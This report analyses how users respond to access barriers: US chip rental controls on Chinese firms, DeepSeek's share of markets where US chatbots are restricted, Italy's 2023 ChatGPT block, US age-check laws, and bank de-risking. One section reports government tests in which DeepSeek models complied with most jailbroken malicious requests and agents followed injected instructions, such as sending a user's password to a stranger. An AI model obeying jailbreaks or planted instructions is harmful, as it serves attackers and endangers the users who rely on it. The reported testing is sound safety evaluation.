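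Holland & Knight also lists a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions that involve only certain preapproved entities. WilmerHale, Katten and Morrison Foerster mention only the other five countries as new. The firms may be describing the same rule differently, because Morrison Foerster says the rule also restores older licence requirements for several groups of countries, and the UAE is in one of those groups.

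BIS can add more countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department will watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and may respond by restricting imports or putting companies on the Entity List.

### The end of the control on model weights

The repeal of the Diffusion Rule also ended its control on unpublished model weights, which changed nothing in practice because companies had never had to comply. The American government now has a detailed rule about the chips used to train a model, but no general licence requirement written for the finished model, which somebody could copy onto a few disks.

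Developers still have commercial reasons to guard their weights, and BIS can still send one of them an "is informed" letter, as it did to Anthropic in June. The November rule similarly lets BIS inform a company that particular chip shipments need a licence because the chips might end up serving restricted renters.

### Whether BIS had the authority

WilmerHale doubts that existing law supports the whole rule. BIS had told companies for years that providing computing capacity was a service outside its regulations. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which it seemingly would not have needed if it already had this power. That bill, now stalled, passed the House by 369 to 22, according to The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity*.

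BIS could reply that an agency may support a bill just to remove doubt. Its rule also mostly regulates hardware shipments, and American export law has long made licences depend on what the buyer will do with the goods. Barring a seller from shipping chips to a data centre that serves Lantern is much like barring one from shipping a machine tool to a missile factory. In the rule, BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls".

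That argument is fairly convincing for new shipments, but less so for chips already abroad. BIS can describe a change of use as a transfer, but a data centre that has rented chips to Lantern since 2024 has not changed how it uses them. WilmerHale points out that BIS does not identify which prohibition a licence for such a data centre would lift. The threat of future export restrictions suggests that BIS is relying on a more practical incentive, operators' desire to buy more American chips.

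### The claim that rentals were already illegal

BIS also says many of the earlier rentals already needed a licence. An October 2023 rule requires a licence to send chips anywhere "for an entity" whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a restricted country. Most companies took this to mean the buyer or recipient of the chips. In the new preamble, BIS says the phrase also covers shipments to a data centre where such a company is the only or main remote user, with more than 50 percent of the computing power.

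This older test can apply where the new threshold doesn't, and vice versa. If Lantern rents 300 of a data centre's 500 H100s, it uses 60 percent of the capacity but only about 4.7 million TPP, well below the 12 million threshold. If it rents 1,000 of a data centre's 100,000 H100s, it uses 1 percent of the capacity, but its 15.8 million TPP is over the threshold.

BIS advises companies that broke the older rule to report themselves, but Katten recommends talking to a lawyer first. Morrison Foerster says BIS's assertions about past deployments are open to dispute, and National Law Review suggests that BIS is presenting a new requirement as one that had existed for years.

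BIS's two positions can be reconciled, at least in principle. The 2009 and 2014 opinions covered providing computing power as a service, while the 2023 rule covers shipping the chip, so a company might need a licence to ship a chip but not to rent it out. But BIS let the rentals grow for three years without plainly explaining this distinction. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), BIS issued guidance on the 2023 requirement as late as 31 May 2026. A company that had read the older opinions and was then penalised for a shipment in 2024 could reasonably complain about lack of notice.

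### Ordinary use of an American model

The November rule governs chips and doesn't require anyone to check who uses ChatGPT. Someone in Shanghai who uses Claude through a VPN still breaks Anthropic's terms, but the chip rule doesn't apply to them. The rule also doesn't forbid American developers from selling to Chinese-owned subsidiaries in Singapore.

The rule could complicate those sales, because it counts a data centre as indirectly serving a restricted company if the data centre's customer is "providing" AI models to that company. Suppose an American developer runs its model on rented chips in Ireland and answers prompts from Lantern's Singapore subsidiary. "Providing" a model more naturally means handing over the model itself than answering prompts with it, but a cautious data centre might still ask about the developer's customers before it orders more chips.

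Small renters are mostly unaffected. If Lena rented a server with eight H100s in Osaka to run an open-weight model, she would use about 127,000 TPP, or one percent of the threshold. Even a Chinese-owned customer could rent that much under the new section, as long as the data centre's other restricted customers left enough of the threshold unused. Some operators may still find it cheaper to refuse all Chinese-owned customers than to track how much computing power they rent.

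### What Chinese companies have done so far

Before the rule existed, Chinese AI companies were contacting data centres abroad to reserve Nvidia capacity because they expected new restrictions, according to an early November Reuters report carried by The Business Times. Traders in China's grey market had also begun to stockpile smuggled chips, according to the report. It relies on a few anonymous sources and gives no figure for how much capacity anyone secured.

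Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* describes the rule's first week. Bankers were reconsidering a plan to finance chips for Aolani Cloud, a Singapore company that planned to provide computing power to ByteDance. Industry insiders said Chinese companies were looking into renting chips in the United States and Europe through local entities without obvious ties to China. These are early signs of rentals ending and of attempts to evade the rule, but nobody has yet published figures on how many rentals ended or where the renters went.

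The same article reports that DeepSeek has been training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips. The November rule didn't cause this substitution, because the training had already begun. DeepSeek had also kept its training in China when other companies moved theirs abroad.

### Where the renters could go

Chinese chips are already a good substitute for some work. The Independent Singapore's *China's AI champions shift training to Southeast Asia* (2025) reports that, even when rentals were available, Chinese companies were increasingly using domestic chips to run finished models, partly because they were cheaper. Training is harder to move to Chinese chips. Hindustan Times reports that China's leading laboratories still depend on Nvidia for their flagship models, above all in the early stages of training, and that the chips Huawei plans to introduce in 2027 will be slower than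 Nvidia's best. Huawei compensates by connecting very large numbers of chips. If V5 turns out well, the case for Huawei as a substitute will be much stronger.

Renting in small lots would keep each data centre below the threshold, but it would not replace a large cluster. A company that needed 29,000 H100s would have to find about 39 data centres, each with 757 to spare and no other large restricted customers. It would then have to connect them to train a single model, and connected data centres count as one. Small lots are more useful for experiments, adjusting an existing model, or answering users' questions.

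The most serious weakness is probably that chips can be rented through undeclared intermediaries. Lantern could pay a Danish firm with Danish owners to rent them, and the data centre and the Texas exporter might never learn who was using them. The insiders in Hindustan Times expect such arrangements to be risky, and they think large enough clusters will be hard to find. Size does make this kind of evasion difficult, because an unknown Danish firm that suddenly rents 29,000 chips for several months will attract attention. In the distillation campaigns that Anthropic alleges, prompts could be divided among thousands of ordinary-looking accounts.

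Daniel Nishball of SemiAnalysis, an AI infrastructure research firm, told Hindustan Times that the rule will "close the door to most Chinese lab remote access". If he is right and the Institute for Progress estimate is roughly accurate, China could lose up to a quarter of its AI computing capacity. The loss would be smaller if BIS grants licences or companies find replacements. But it would mostly affect training, where replacements are scarcest, so the overall figure may understate the effect on the leading laboratories.

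A Chinese company can also rent chips in the United States. National Law Review notes that section 744.24 covers only foreign data centres, because chips installed in an American one have never been exported. If Lantern rented openly in Virginia, American courts and investigators could reach its provider far more easily than one in Malaysia. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have made the provider verify Lantern's identity and report some of its training runs, but the November rule requires neither. The companies looking for local entities to rent through evidently don't expect providers to accept them under their own names.

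Better evidence may come from Southeast Asia. According to The Vanguard USA, Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. If power use falls after the February deadline, chips that Chinese companies used to rent may be idle. If it doesn't, the operators may have found new customers, or the old ones may have returned under different names.

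## DeepSeek's share where US services are restricted

Most people whom American developers turn away only want a chatbot, and the Chinese company DeepSeek offers one for free. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates that in late 2025 DeepSeek had 89 percent of the market in China, 56 percent in Belarus, 49 percent in Cuba and 43 percent in Russia. Its share was low in North America and most of Europe.

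ClickOrlando's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (2026) gives Microsoft's estimates of DeepSeek's share in more countries, including about 25 percent in Iran, 23 percent in Syria, and 11 to 14 percent in Ethiopia, Uganda and several other African countries.

DeepSeek may have a large share of a country's market but few users there, if few people in the country use AI. The table therefore lists these market shares alongside Microsoft's estimates of how many people aged 15 to 64 used AI. The last column is the product of the two, which assumes that "market share" means a share of users.

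| Country | DeepSeek's market share (%) | People who use AI (%) | People who use DeepSeek (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 89 | 16.3 | 14.5 |
| Belarus | 56 | 8.4 | 4.7 |
| Cuba | 49 | 6.1 | 3.0 |
| Russia | 43 | 8.0 | 3.4 |
| Iran | 25 | 10.7 | 2.7 |
| Syria | 23 | 7.1 | 1.6 |
| Ethiopia, Uganda | 11 to 14 | 6.8 | 0.7 to 1.0 |

Outside China, DeepSeek's users were a small part of the population even where it led the market. In the United States, where 28.3 percent of working-age people used AI, DeepSeek would have needed a 12 percent market share to have as many users per head as it had in Russia.

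### How Microsoft made the estimates

*Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains how Microsoft estimates the number of AI users in a country. Microsoft starts with anonymised data from Windows computers that show visits to a list of AI sites, and leaves out people with less than 90 minutes of use a month. It then adjusts for how many people own a computer and how much of the country's internet traffic comes from phones.

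Suppose 30 percent of a country's Windows users visit AI sites, and the adjustment for computer ownership is 0.5. Then 15 percent of working-age people use AI on a computer. If phones and computers carry equal traffic, the method assumes that another 15 percent use AI on a phone. Some people do both, so it subtracts the expected overlap (15 percent of 15 percent, or about 2 percent), which leaves 28 percent.

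Microsoft cites this method for its count of AI users but doesn't explain how it calculated DeepSeek's market share. If it used the same data, the shares have several weaknesses.

Misra and colleagues warn that they have limited data from Russia and Iran, and to some extent from China. This is probably the worst problem with the data, because these countries matter most here. Where few users agree to send data, the researchers mix the country's figure with the world average. If users in a country agree half as often as the average, the country's own figure gets half the weight. If 6 percent of that country's observed users visit AI sites and 16 percent do worldwide, the calculation would use 11 percent.

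The list of sites also leaves out some of DeepSeek's competitors, including ByteDance's Doubao and Moonshot's Kimi. It does include two Chinese rivals, Baidu's ERNIE Bot and Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen, and the Russian services Alice and GigaChat. If another 60 people used only Doubao for every 100 Chinese users of the listed sites, DeepSeek's 89 percent share would fall to about 56 percent. This omission affects the Russian figure less.

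According to ClickOrlando, DeepSeek's share tended to be higher where it was the default chatbot on common phones from Chinese makers such as Huawei. Measuring chatbot use on computers and assuming it is the same on phones would miss much of this effect, so it may understate DeepSeek's share in countries where most people go online by phone.

The method also can't detect use of DeepSeek's model by people who download it and run it privately, or who use it through another company's product. The shares therefore measure use of DeepSeek's own website and app, and are weak evidence of how much people use its open-weight models.

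Microsoft also has a commercial interest because it sells AI products that compete with DeepSeek. It banned its own staff from using DeepSeek in 2025. Microsoft describes a race between the United States and China to spread their national models, and calls open-source AI a possible "geopolitical instrument" for China. An American seller of AI could use that argument to ask its government for help abroad. Microsoft's commercial interest probably affected which findings it emphasised more than it affected the counts, but outsiders can't check the counts because the data are private.

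### The later editions

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), published in May, updates the number of AI users but gives no market shares for DeepSeek. Between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, the share of people using AI in restricted countries grew by 31 percent in Iran, 28 percent in Belarus and 25 percent in Russia, compared with about 18 percent worldwide. All three started from a low level, and Microsoft doesn't say which services the new users chose.

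China's figure barely changed, from 16.3 to 16.4 percent. Chinese use may have levelled off, or people may have been moving from DeepSeek to Doubao, which the count omits.

The next edition came out in September. Infobae's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026) reports that worldwide use had reached 18.8 percent in June. On open-weight models, VietNamNet's *Việt Nam đứng sau một nước Đông Nam Á* cites the growth of Spaces, small AI applications published on Hugging Face, from 124,000 at the end of 2023 to 1.46 million in September 2026. That shows strong interest in building with such models, but the figure is global and covers applications of every kind, so it can't replace the missing market shares.

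### Whether the bans explain the pattern

People in the countries at the top of the table can't easily use American chatbots, but they face different barriers. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in Russia, Belarus, Cuba or China. The Chinese government also blocks foreign chatbots, so people there would still need a VPN if OpenAI changed its policy. Iran's government also filters much of the foreign internet.

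China's 89 percent can't measure the effect of the American companies' bans, because Chinese services would dominate in China even without them. Belarus, Cuba and Russia are better cases, though Cuba's poor internet access makes its share harder to interpret.

Africa gives a rough idea of how widely DeepSeek is used where US services aren't banned. Microsoft estimates that use of DeepSeek in Africa was two to four times that in other regions, and the reasons it gives have little to do with US companies refusing users. DeepSeek is free and doesn't require a credit card, which many Africans don't have. DeepSeek, Huawei and other Chinese companies also promoted it through partnerships and telecom operators.

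If these advantages alone bring DeepSeek about 12 percent of the market, as in Ethiopia or Uganda, they leave 31 points of its share unexplained in Russia, 37 in Cuba and 44 in Belarus. The bans are the most likely explanation. The subtraction is crude, because Belarus differs from Ethiopia in many other ways and the African countries with published figures may be those where DeepSeek did best. But errors of a few points wouldn't close gaps this large.

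Iran and Syria fit the pattern less well. DeepSeek's shares there are only 11 to 13 points above the African level and about half its share in Belarus. One possible reason is that Iranians have long used VPNs to get round their own government's filters, and can use the same VPNs to reach ChatGPT instead of switching to DeepSeek. This is a guess, because Microsoft's published figures don't show which services the other three-quarters of Iranian users chose.

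DeepSeek was barely used in Israel and South Korea. Microsoft attributes this to established alternatives that already met people's needs. South Koreans, for instance, are keen users of ChatGPT. This suggests that being free isn't enough to win a market where American services are available and people can pay for them. According to ClickOrlando, Australia, Germany and the United States have tried to limit DeepSeek's use because of alleged security risks, which may explain part of its low share in those countries.

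Misra and colleagues found that the share of Chinese people using AI rose from 8 to 20 percent after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. The 20 percent is a three-month average at the peak and is higher than the figures Microsoft later published. The barriers to American services were already in place, so they can't explain the timing. Many of the new users had apparently stopped using the listed chatbots, or never started, before a good free service appeared.

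A ban can appear to work until refused users have a good alternative. If Belarusians behaved like Chinese users, a 2024 survey would have found that most refused users had stopped using AI, while one in late 2025 would have found that many had switched to another service, even though the ban hadn't changed.

### Whether refused users gave up

AI use is low in all the restricted countries except China, perhaps because bans still make many people give up. One test is to compare these countries with nearby ones of similar income. Output per person is about $13,800 in Russia and $12,900 in Kazakhstan, but in late 2025 only 8.0 percent of people in Russia used AI, compared with 13.7 percent in Kazakhstan. In Belarus, 8.4 percent did, compared with 15.5 percent in Azerbaijan, which is slightly poorer.

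However, Armenia is slightly richer than Belarus and had only 6.6 percent. Three neighbours are too few to settle the matter, especially when the Russian data are thin. The comparison is consistent with considerable drop-out in Russia and perhaps none in Belarus.

Better evidence would come from a country where access changed. If an American developer opened its service in Belarus, or closed it in Kazakhstan, comparing DeepSeek's share before and after would show how many people the ban had moved to DeepSeek. Microsoft has published only one set of market shares, so nobody can make that comparison with its data.

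### American businesses that face no ban

Some customers move to Chinese models without having been refused service elsewhere. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from the payment card company Ramp. Among Ramp's customers that spend money on AI, the share paying for platforms that serve open models rose from 4.5 percent in January 2026 to 6.1 percent in July.

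Ramp counts payments to the platforms, which also offer American open models, so the figure doesn't show how many businesses use Chinese ones. It would also miss companies that download a model for free. But the businesses in Ramp's data are mostly American and could have bought from OpenAI or Anthropic, and they increased their use of the alternatives by about a third in six months. Any study of a ban's effect should allow for this trend, because some customers who leave would have left anyway.

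Most of the businesses seem to be adding open models to what they already buy. Nolan reports that in July the share of businesses paying Anthropic rose 1.1 points to 43.5 percent, and the share paying OpenAI rose slightly to 39.7 percent. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, found no drop in spending on either company.

There are exceptions for particular tasks. Thomson Reuters moved document review from Claude to its own model, developed from Alibaba's Qwen. The legal technology company Harvey, which used to customise closed American models, trained its latest model on top of Moonshot's Kimi K3. Open models appeal to companies partly because they are cheaper and can be adapted to a company's own work. Companies also worry less that a developer will use their data to train a competing product.

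These reasons apply to refused users too. A Russian programmer who starts using DeepSeek because of a ban may find it cheap and good enough, and keep using it after the ban ends.

### How accountable the alternatives are

A refused user who switches to a Chinese model can access it in several ways, which differ in accountability even when the model is the same. The table compares three of these ways on the four features of an accountable provider.

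| Feature | DeepSeek's own chatbot | US company hosting an open-weight model | Model on the user's own machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows its users | Has account details, but no payment details for free use | Usually has billing details | There is no provider |
| Keeps records | Can log every prompt | Can log prompts, unless it has promised customers not to | Only if the user does |
| Acts on misuse | Can refuse requests and close accounts | Can do the same and add its own filters | Nobody can intervene |
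| Answers to a regulator or court | In China | In the United States | Only the user does |

The people in Microsoft's estimates are in the first column. DeepSeek can see what they ask, and could stop a Belarusian who was using it to write ransomware. But an American victim would need help from DeepSeek or the Chinese authorities to identify that person. If the same Belarusian used ChatGPT through a VPN, OpenAI would have the logs, perhaps under a false name, and an American court could order it to hand them over. On this measure, evading the restrictions may be less harmful than switching to DeepSeek.

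Moving to DeepSeek also affects what honest users read. According to ClickOrlando, Juan Lavista Ferres, who leads the Microsoft laboratory behind the estimates, told the Associated Press that DeepSeek is good at mathematics and coding. He said it answers some political questions very differently from American models, in line with China's internet restrictions.

An American host is closer to OpenAI than to DeepSeek in accountability, even if the model it serves is Chinese, because its customers usually pay and American courts have jurisdiction over it. This arrangement fits most of the businesses in Ramp's data, but it depends on the contract between the host and the developer. Nolan cites a Reuters report that Moonshot is negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google to let them host Kimi K3 for a share of the revenue, and that the parties haven't agreed on who may see which data.

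People who use a model hosted by an American company may not know who made it. Zhipu, which also calls itself Z.ai, made Ox Alpha, the anonymous model on OpenRouter. The company confirmed this in the last week of August and renamed the model GLM-5.3-Flash.

The lack of a provider matters less when the user is an established company. If Thomson Reuters's document-review model leaks a client's secrets, for example, the client knows whom to sue. The problem in the third column is therefore worst when the users are individuals or groups who are hard to find.

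### Safeguards on the models themselves

Where there is no accountable provider, the main protection left is the model's own training to refuse harmful requests. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published tests in which its staff sent DeepSeek's models plainly malicious requests using a common jailbreak, which is wording meant to get past a model's refusals. R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model at the time, complied with 94 percent of the requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested.

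The Center also tested whether malicious instructions could divert AI agents from the tasks users had given them. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents built on American frontier models. This is mainly a risk to honest users, whose agent might send a password to a stranger.

The tests are more than a year old and DeepSeek has released newer models, so the numbers may be out of date. The Center is also part of the Commerce Department, which runs the export controls on China. Better refusals would have a limited effect in an open-weight model, because users who download the model can train it not to refuse. They would do more good in DeepSeek's own chatbot, where the company controls the model and can add filters that users can't remove.

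### How far open models trail closed ones

Attackers who are refused access to closed models can switch to open-weight ones, which the UK AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 were four to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. If that's right, even a ban that nobody evades would delay their access to a given cyber capability by about half a year.

The gap may be smaller for other work. According to Nolan, Kimi K3 came close to the leading closed models at coding and at working as an agent. Harvey says its version of Kimi K3 beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on complex legal tasks. Harvey is describing its own product, which had extra training for such tasks, but the claim shows that a general gap may be a poor guide to performance on a particular job.

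The cyber gap could also shrink. In August, Nolan reported a widespread belief that a larger, unreleased version of GLM-5.3 would rival the best American models at hacking. If that proves correct, attackers whom OpenAI turns away from its cyber models could run an equivalent themselves, without an identity check or a wait.

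## Italy's ChatGPT block and US age checks

Microsoft's market shares show where people in restricted countries ended up, but not what they would have done without a barrier. In two other cases, researchers can compare behavior before and after a barrier was imposed with behavior in places that had none. Italians lost access to ChatGPT for most of April 2023, and since January 2023 a growing number of US states have required pornography sites to check visitors' ages.

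### Why ChatGPT left Italy and came back

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued an urgent order that temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. According to La Voce di New York (2023), the authority said OpenAI had not told people how it used their data and had no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models. A data breach had also affected ChatGPT on 20 March. The authority's later decision on the case states that the order was also based on ChatGPT's lack of any age filter, although the service was meant for people over 13 (Garante Privacy, 2024).

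The order restricted OpenAI's use of data, and OpenAI responded by blocking Italian users itself, according to the European legal newsletter IRIS Merlin. The authority gave the company until 30 April to make changes. ChatGPT returned two days before the deadline, Blitz Quotidiano reported. Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* explains that OpenAI had added a form that let Europeans keep their chats out of its training data. The authority still wanted an age-verification system.

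### The effect on Italian programmers

The economists Kreitmeir and Raschky studied the block within weeks in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023). They used public records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, for 1,786 users in Italy and 6,407 in Austria and France. They subtracted the change in Austrian and French activity after the block from the change in Italian activity, to remove the effect of anything that affected all three countries alike.

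The study's headline result was that Italian output fell by about 50 percent in the first two business days and then recovered. That figure covers only releases, which are finished versions of a program that others can install, and only users who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile. On a typical day 2.4 percent of these users issued a release, and the block lowered that by an estimated 1.2 percentage points. The estimate is imprecise, as its standard error implies a 95 percent range from a fall of about 10 percent to one of about 90 percent. Broader measures of activity showed no significant change, and neither did releases by users without an affiliation.

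The same economists replaced this paper a year later with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), so the 50 percent figure is mainly of historical interest. The new version covers more than 36,000 users, adds Spain to the comparison group, and no longer reports releases separately in its main results. It finds no significant effect on overall output. Experienced programmers resolved somewhat fewer reported problems in their code. Less experienced programmers (those who joined GitHub in 2017 or later) became about 10 percent more likely to record some output in the first two business days after the block began.

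Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT may have been slowing beginners down with wrong answers they couldn't recognise. They cite a test in which it answered 52 percent of 517 programming questions incorrectly. It may also just have distracted them. Most of the rise in beginners' output loses statistical significance once the economists correct for having tested many outcomes. A rise in the share of beginners' proposed code changes that project owners accepted remains significant after the correction.

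*Beyond Code* (2025), another study of software developers, estimates that productivity in Italy fell by 8.7 percent immediately after the block began. The three results differ partly because the studies measure different things, but all three would understate the block's effect if some users evaded it. For example, if 40 percent of affected users kept access through a VPN and lost no productivity, a measured fall of 8.7 percent would mean a fall of 14.5 percent among the rest (8.7 ÷ 0.6).

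### Signs of evasion in Italy

The evidence that Italians looked for ways around the block is stronger than the evidence on output. On Monday 3 April, the first working day after the block, Google searches about VPNs in Italy were 52.2 points above the level that Kreitmeir and Raschky estimated from other EU countries. These points are on an index that measures each day's searches relative to the busiest day, so they do not mean that searches rose by 52 percent. The difference averaged 20.6 points over the week and faded after a few days, perhaps because people had found a VPN that worked.

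Kreitmeir and Raschky also looked at Tor, a network that hides a user's location by passing traffic through several volunteers' computers, because searches for VPNs don't show whether people used them. Ordinary Tor use barely changed, but use of Tor's unlisted entry points, called bridges, rose by about 9 percent. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that bridges helped users avoid being turned away by ChatGPT. This is doubtful, because a bridge hides Tor from the network a person connects through, not from the website they visit. Bridges would be more useful to someone whose employer blocks Tor, and the 2024 paper notes that many companies forbid such tools.

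None of this shows how many ChatGPT users evaded the block, and it provides little evidence about how many switched to other tools. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, stayed available during the block, and some programmers may have relied on it more, but the studies didn't measure that. Italy is also a single country observed for a few days just before Easter, so anything else that happened only there that week would distort the results.

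### Age checks in US states

The US age-check laws offer many more places and dates to compare than Italy's block. Louisiana's law, which took effect on 1 January 2023, requires websites with more than a third pornographic content to verify users' ages with a government identity document or a commercial checking service. Sites that don't comply face fines of up to $5,000 a day. The Supreme Court upheld a similar Texas law by 6 votes to 3 in June 2025. By January 2026, 25 states had such laws in force, according to *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026).

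Of the two largest sites, Pornhub introduced age checks in Louisiana but withdrew from almost every other state that passed a law requiring them. XVideos, which is based in the Czech Republic, ignored the laws and stayed open to everyone.

Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, used Google data to measure what people searched for before and after the laws. Their synthetic-control method combines states without a law into an artificial comparison state whose searches, before the law took effect, closely match those of the state that passed it. The gap that opens between the two afterwards is the law's estimated effect. They used a version of the method that handles many states whose laws started on different dates.

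Lang and colleagues registered their hypotheses and main method in advance, which makes it harder to pick a flattering result afterwards, although they later dropped some search terms and one planned test. Over the three months after a law took effect, searches for Pornhub fell by 51 percent, while searches for XVideos rose by 48.1 percent, those for "VPN" by 23.6 percent and those for "porn" by 4.3 percent. They also tried 800 combinations of dates, methods and other choices for each term. The direction of the effect matched their prediction in at least 98 percent of combinations for three of the terms, and in 81 percent for VPNs. The journal version, *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (2026), has the same main figures.

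Pornhub started with about three times as many searches as XVideos, so the two main percentages don't cancel out. Out of every 100 searches for either site, about 75 were originally for Pornhub and 25 for XVideos. Pornhub then lost 38 and XVideos gained 12, which left each with about 37. On these figures, XVideos picked up roughly a third of the searches that Pornhub lost.

Outside Louisiana, most users found Pornhub closed, much as Italians had found ChatGPT, so this doesn't show how people respond to being asked for documents. Louisiana is a better test of a document check, though a mild one, because the site receives only confirmation that a visitor is an adult. Searches for Pornhub fell and searches for XVideos rose there too, but VPN searches rose by an average of only 3.3 points on Google's 100-point scale, compared with 13.3 points across all the states. That might mean people are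 less inclined to evade a check they can pass, but the uncertainty range for Louisiana is −7.2 to 13.8, so the difference could be chance.

Lin, Lieu and colleagues tested document checks more directly in a small experiment, *Carded by the Internet*. They sent 99 people to a simulated gambling site with one of six kinds of age check. People who only had to tick a box were the most likely to complete the check. Each group had only about 16 people, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

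### From searches to visits

Searches are an imperfect measure of visits. People can type an address or use a bookmark, and someone who searches for "VPN" may only be curious after reading about the law. Google's figures are relative, so they don't show the number of searches, and they don't separate teenagers from adults. Lang and colleagues found that worldwide searches for Pornhub and XVideos correlated fairly closely with estimates of the sites' traffic (0.84 and 0.81, respectively). But that relationship could weaken in a state where a law has just changed how people reach the sites.

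VPNs cause a more serious problem, because Google infers location from the network address. If a Texan connects through Colorado and searches for Pornhub, Google counts the search in Colorado. The method then records a fall in Texas, and possibly a rise in the comparison group, even though the person still visits the site.

In *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, Brown, Davis and Pope (2026) avoided this problem by using browsing records from a panel of about 550,000 American internet users. Software on the panel members' devices recorded the sites they visited, and the researchers knew which state each device belonged to even when a VPN was on. They compared states where Pornhub had closed with states where it had not, or not yet.

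Before the restrictions, the average device spent 4.68 minutes a week on the 25 largest adult sites. Almost half of that time was on sites that never complied with the laws. The table shows what happened to the other 2.39 minutes in the second month after the restrictions began.

| Response | Minutes per week | Share of time on complying sites (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion: time that stayed on complying sites | 1.41 | 59 |
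| Substitution: time that moved to non-complying sites | 0.49 | 21 |
| Drop-out: time no longer spent on these sites | 0.49 | 21 |

Evasion was therefore almost three times as common as substitution, even though very similar sites were free and easy to reach. The search data could not have shown this. Almost all the substitution went to XVideos and its sister site XNXX, with no sign of a move to obscure sites outside the top 25, which critics of such laws often predict.

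The evasion figure is an inference, since the records don't show whether a VPN was on. Brown and colleagues count all remaining time on complying sites as evasion, including time spent by people who passed an age check or only looked at the closure notice. They argue that both amounts of time are small. The panel is also unusual in that computers make up 87 percent of its devices, while Pornhub says about 92 percent of its American visits come from mobile devices. The panel's software also doesn't record private browsing.

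The panel includes no minors, whom the laws are meant to protect. People aged 18 to 24 cut back less than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because more of them used VPNs, which suggests that teenagers might evade the checks too. But use fell more on computers in homes with children than in homes without. Brown and colleagues consider the evidence on minors inconclusive.

### The United Kingdom since July 2025

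Britain began requiring age checks on pornography sites in July 2025. Techdirt's *UK Age Verification Data Confirms What Critics Always Predicted* (2025) reports on a Washington Post analysis of estimated British visits to 90 large sites, and says users moved from sites that check ages to sites that don't. That fits the American results, but Techdirt goes too far in concluding that the law accomplishes nothing apart from surveillance, because many other people may have given up instead of switching sites.

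The British figures are also harder to interpret. The law covers the whole country, so there is no neighbouring region without checks to compare with. If the estimates locate visitors by network address, as Google does, a Londoner who switches to a VPN drops out of the British figures, just like someone who stops visiting.

### How far the results apply to frontier AI

Moving from Pornhub to XVideos takes seconds and costs nothing. Some AI users can switch nearly as easily, but companies with contracts and products built around one model can't. The alternatives may also be worse, as open-weight models still were for cyber work in mid-2026. For both reasons, refused AI users should be less likely to switch than adult-site visitors, and more of them should have to choose between evading the checks and dropping out.

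AI checks are also harder to evade, at least where the developer checks payment details or identity documents as well as location. Pornhub checks only the user's network address, so a VPN is enough to get around its block. The 59 percent figure is therefore a better guide to a simple regional block on a free chatbot than to the identity checks for cyber models. Even for a regional block it may be too high, because an AI developer can watch for suspicious accounts and close them.

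The Italian and American barriers also applied to whole populations, most of whom wanted ordinary things, and the averages describe those people. The American figures are shares of time, so they give heavy users more weight. If a developer refuses 1,000 people access to a cyber model, two of them criminals, and 205 give up, the drop-out rate is 20.5%. That rate is the same whether both criminals give up, in which case the rule has worked very well, or both evade it and two honest testers give up instead.

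The studies also cover no more than a few months, which is too short to show whether people who gave up return once a good alternative appears, as many in China seem to have done after DeepSeek released R1.

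## Banks that drop customers under sanctions and money-laundering rules

Governments have made banks check their customers for decades, so the record is much longer than for Italy's ChatGPT block or the American age checks. Many banks have dropped whole classes of customers because checking them costs more than the banks earn from them. This is called de-risking, and the authorities say they never wanted it.

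### Where the duties come from

The main American law, the Bank Secrecy Act, dates from 1970. Congress later expanded it, according to a proposed rule from FinCEN (2026), the Treasury bureau that administers the act. A 1992 law let the Treasury set minimum standards for banks' programmes against money laundering. After the attacks of September 2001, another law made the programmes mandatory and added requirements to identify customers.

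The international standards come from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989. Its Recommendation 10 lists the four steps of a customer check. The FATF can't fine a bank, but it publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and banks elsewhere tend to treat business with those countries as risky.

Since 2018, American banks have also had to identify the people who own and run a company. National Law Review's *FinCEN's Proposed CDD Rule* explains that a bank must identify everyone who owns 25 percent or more of the company, directly or indirectly, and one person who runs it. The bank must verify their identities, but it may take the customer's word that they are the owners unless it has reason to doubt it. Banks had hoped to check the answers against a government database. According to Sanneh (2026), in *Beneficial ownership regime's demise removes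 tool for banks*, that hope ended in August 2026, when FinCEN permanently exempted American businesses from reporting their owners.

Once an account is open, the bank has to monitor it and report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more to the government. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Report Offers Weak Insight on Causation but Lists Steps* (2023) notes that financial institutions file over four million of these reports a year and that no institution has been punished for filing too many. But a bank that misses a launderer can face large penalties. The US government collected over $5 billion in Bank Secrecy Act penalties between 2009 and 2015, according to *Remittances to Fragile Countries* (2018) by GAO, the audit agency of Congress.

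### Sanctions and the 50 percent rule

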